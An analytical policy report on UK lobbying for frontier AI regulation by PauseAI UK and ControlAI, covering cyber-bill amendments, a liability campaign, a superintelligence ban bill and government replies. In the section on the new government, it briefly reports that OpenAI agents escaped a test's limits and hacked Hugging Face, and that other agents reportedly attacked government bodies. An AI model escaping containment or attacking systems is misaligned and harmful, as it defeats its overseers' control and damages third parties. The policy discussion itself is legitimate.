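On the eve of the Westminster Hall debate, ControlAI announced that more than 100 British lawmakers supported its own campaign (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). The lawmakers joined ControlAI's list by backing a separate statement, which makes a different request from PauseAI UK's letter. The two campaigns are easy to confuse because both groups warn of human extinction and were lobbying Parliament in the same months. Some of ControlAI's people also watched the debate from the public gallery, and Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, remarked on them in her speech.

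ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain can manage the risks if the government brings in the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful AI. An MP who signs it is therefore asking for the law promised in Labour's manifesto, which the letter to Hassabis did not ask for. ControlAI also had lawyers draft a complete bill, and presented it to the prime minister's office.

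ControlAI also used a different method. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff working on British politicians. They wrote to parliamentarians, briefed them one at a time, and asked them there to support the statement publicly. According to lgonza, the staff had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, and about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after meeting them. By then the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster.

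ControlAI also tried constituents' emails, but they worked far less well. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000, and lgonza estimates that these brought in only five to ten supporters, or at most one per thousand emails. PauseAI UK relied on volunteers' emails and still got 14 MPs to sign its letter. That doesn't mean its emails were better, because signing a letter that criticises Google is easier for an MP, especially a Labour one, than publicly calling on the government to keep an awkward promise.

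PauseAI UK and ControlAI often won over the same politicians. Of the 63 who signed PauseAI UK's letter, 40 were also on ControlAI's list by May 2026, including 11 of the 14 MPs, so adding the two totals would count those 40 twice. Some may have heard the case for regulation from ControlAI before a PauseAI volunteer wrote to them, and others may have heard it from PauseAI first. Dodds, who asked the sharpest question in the debate, is a ControlAI supporter but did not sign the letter. Russell and Dawn Butler, the Labour MP who chaired the debate, are also ControlAI supporters. Mohamed, who signed the letter and thanked PauseAI in the Commons, is not on ControlAI's list.

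## What has happened to the bill and to PauseAI UK's demands since 2025?

At the start of 2026 PauseAI UK still had no frontier AI bill to amend, so it turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers were already taking through Parliament. That bill tightens the rules on how power companies, water suppliers and other essential services protect their computer systems and report incidents.

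### Amendments to the cyber bill

In January PauseAI UK (2026) sent evidence, including draft amendments, to the committee of MPs examining the bill. Its main proposal dealt with AI systems that fail in ways nobody has seen before. For example, an AI system controlling a water company's pumps might start behaving strangely one night, and an engineer might switch to manual control before any customer loses water. Under the bill, an incident's seriousness depends mainly on how many people it affects, for how long and over what area, so the company might not have to report the failure. Another company using the same system could then have the same failure with no engineer there to notice it.

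Under PauseAI UK's wording, a new kind of AI failure would have counted towards making an incident reportable, even if somebody had prevented the harm. The national team that handles cyber incidents would then have had 72 hours to send the technical details to AISI, which could look for patterns and warn others. The proposal covered malfunctions as well as attacks. PauseAI UK cited the Gemini 2.5 Pro case as evidence that AISI could not depend on companies to volunteer information.

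Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who had secured the December debate, tabled this proposal. It became eight amendments because similar words had to go into several parts of the bill, and PauseAI UK wrote most of the text. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, moved them on Mohamed's behalf on 5 February, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Spencer told the committee that he had not discussed the amendments' purpose with Mohamed, and he talked mostly about hackers who use AI, a different problem from the faulty pumps. He also asked whether the next King's Speech might revive the AI bill, but the chair, Esther McVey, ruled that this was not relevant.

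Narayan, the AI minister, declined the amendments. He said the bill named no other particular source of risk, and that singling out AI would give it "undue priority". Spencer withdrew them without a vote. In March Narayan answered a written question, published by Parallel Parliament. Its wording was so close to PauseAI UK's that the MP who asked it had probably seen the group's evidence. Narayan replied that companies would have to report any incident above the threshold "regardless of the cause". That would cover an AI failure that cuts off a city's water, but a near miss may never reach the threshold.

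PauseAI UK asked several other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment. The part about AISI reappeared almost word for word when the whole Commons debated the bill on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Amendments without government support had little chance, and MPs rejected one on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The AISI part apparently failed too, since parliamentarians were complaining a month later that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026).

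PauseAI UK thought the bill's most important gap was that it lets ministers order a company to disable equipment that threatens national security without requiring the company to be able to do so. An operator might have no way to isolate a misbehaving AI system, or might leave it running because switching it off would cut power to a hospital. The group wanted operators to build and regularly test an off switch, and to keep a basic service going without the AI.

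In June, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a related new clause that would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency that threatened catastrophe. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold drills. Sobel worked on the clause with ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The two proposals would have worked well together, because ministers could much more easily order a system shut down if the hospitals that depend on it could manage without it.

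### The liability campaign

In June PauseAI UK began asking for a new law of its own, which would make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack on national infrastructure or the making of a biological weapon. In its invitation, PauseAI UK (2026) gave the example of a hacker who had used commercially available AI that February to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the personal data of 195 million people.

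Liability applies after the harm, whereas the testing law Labour promised would apply before a company releases a model. A testing law requires somebody to decide in advance which tests matter, while liability leaves the company to work out how to avoid harm. That makes a liability law simpler to write, and it gives a developer a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and victims in Britain might struggle to collect from a developer abroad. Liability works better against a disaster like the Mexican one than against the extinction that PauseAI UK fears most.

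On 23 June volunteers went to Parliament to ask their MPs to sign an open letter to the prime minister supporting such a law. Those without an appointment could fill in a green card, which staff take into the chamber to ask their MP to come out and meet them. The event page listed 12 people as going. Three constituents from Oxford expected ten minutes with their MP and got 45. The MP had not yet read the letter, so did not commit to signing it at the meeting, but signed it afterwards.

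That is a good result for one afternoon and fits ControlAI's experience with meetings, but it involved only one MP. The government has not brought in a liability law, though a Commons committee listed liability among the gaps in British law that November.

### Did the letter change what Google did?

Miller says that, a couple of months after PauseAI UK published its letter to Demis Hassabis, Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, so this was an improvement, and it went beyond the letter's three formal demands.

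The timing is the only evidence that the letter led Google to give AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro, and Miller himself only points out the order of events. The letter and TIME's questions did reveal that AISI had been left waiting, and having to admit this gave Google a reason not to repeat it. But Google already worked with AISI and may have planned to share the model anyway. Google shared one model late and then one early, which is too short a record to show that it changed its policy. A statement from Google or AISI about when and why they arranged the access would settle the question.

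### A new government, and a bill to ban superintelligence

Work on compulsory pre-release testing lapsed under Keir Starmer. His successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and split responsibility for AI between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan remained AI minister and began attending Cabinet.

In July several of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the hack on 4 September and asked whether he still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body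 (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Drafted by ControlAI, it would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills rarely become law unless the government finds time for them. The Commons was due to consider the bill again on 13 November.

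At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan argued that a ban on superintelligence was unnecessary because Britain in effect already had one. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright argument to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on copied books without permission risks a lawsuit from their owners, but one with licences for its data may train whatever it likes. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and selling it in Britain.

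Narayan was less dismissive in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. The government, Narayan (2026) wrote, was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The October clause

On 12 October the government announced that it would consider strengthening the cyber bill against AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems escape human control. It would also look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

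In February the same minister had turned down amendments on AI incidents and near misses on the grounds that the bill should not single out AI. PauseAI UK could fairly say that he had since accepted part of its argument, but there is no sign that the group changed his mind. Between February and October AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and others had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Those attacks would have worried him even without PauseAI UK's lobbying.

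A week later the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and to stop them recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. On this reading, if an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier".

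Both descriptions can be accurate, because a clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly. Much would depend on the later regulations. On Smith's reading, the clause would let ministers do some of what Labour promised in 2024, since they could compel a frontier developer to submit to tests. But the power would apply to a developer because a power station or data centre relied on its model, whereas the manifesto promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful models whoever used them. The clause by itself would also not require any company to test a model before release.

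Smith also complained that the government had introduced such a large power late, and that Monday 26 October would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. She was right that a power over the world's AI companies deserves more than a day of scrutiny. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the government promised to pass it and to table another amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The government made this promise after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled. In January, PauseAI UK had asked for regular reports to Parliament on the cyber defences of public bodies.

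### The committee's case for a law

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest argument for legislation, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs wrote that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour MPs, so the pressure on the government to keep its manifesto promise came from its own party as well as the opposition.

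They identified ten gaps. Several match what PauseAI UK had complained about or asked for:

- AISI has no legal right to see a model, so Google could give it Gemini 2.5 Pro late.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.

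The committee also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models used only internally, and protection for whistleblowers. Its programme was much bigger than Peter Kyle's 2024 plan. The controls on internal models address Zach Stein-Perlman's objection to PauseAI UK's campaign, which was that most of the risk comes from models before their public release.

The MPs thought Britain needed both its own law and a global convention. They acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction build most of the leading models, and they asked for evidence on a convention that Britain might help to secure in 2027.

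### Why the government preferred an international agreement

Burnham put an international agreement first. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He proposed to use the G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wanted humans to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to be able to check how companies manage the risks. In the meantime, he asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This left British law on frontier models much as it was under Sunak in 2023.

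Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained why on 6 December, telling the BBC that if Britain passed a law, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

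The officials' fear deserves to be taken seriously, because companies give AISI access voluntarily and one that expects a fine may show it less. Britain needs the best models to find flaws in its computer systems before attackers do and, as Smith points out, it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own to fall back on.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a broad AI law and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how much regulation might affect access, though the two markets differ in other ways. The figures suggest that with regulation Britain would get some models late and most of them on time. A compulsory test before release could cause longer delays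 than the EU's rules have, but a duty to report incidents shouldn't delay a release at all. Reynolds's argument is therefore strongest against the compulsory test and fairly weak against several of the committee's other proposals.

Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That depends on companies wanting British customers more than they dislike British rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have large offices in London, so they would have more than sales to lose by staying out of the British market. None of them has yet had to choose between accepting such rules and staying out.

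Earlier in the year Liz Kendall had made a similar argument against a pause, and PauseAI UK had answered that it wanted an international one. In the same statement, the group said the pause would cover only the most powerful systems, not narrow tools such as those for medical diagnosis, and would last until there was clear agreement that people could build and govern frontier systems safely. The group also shared Kendall's worry that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and argued that automating much of the economy would concentrate power further.

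Kendall's objection applies again if America or China refuses to sign, or signs and cheats. Spencer made a similar argument in the December debate. Burnham's compact has the same difficulty, even though it commits governments to much less than a pause would.
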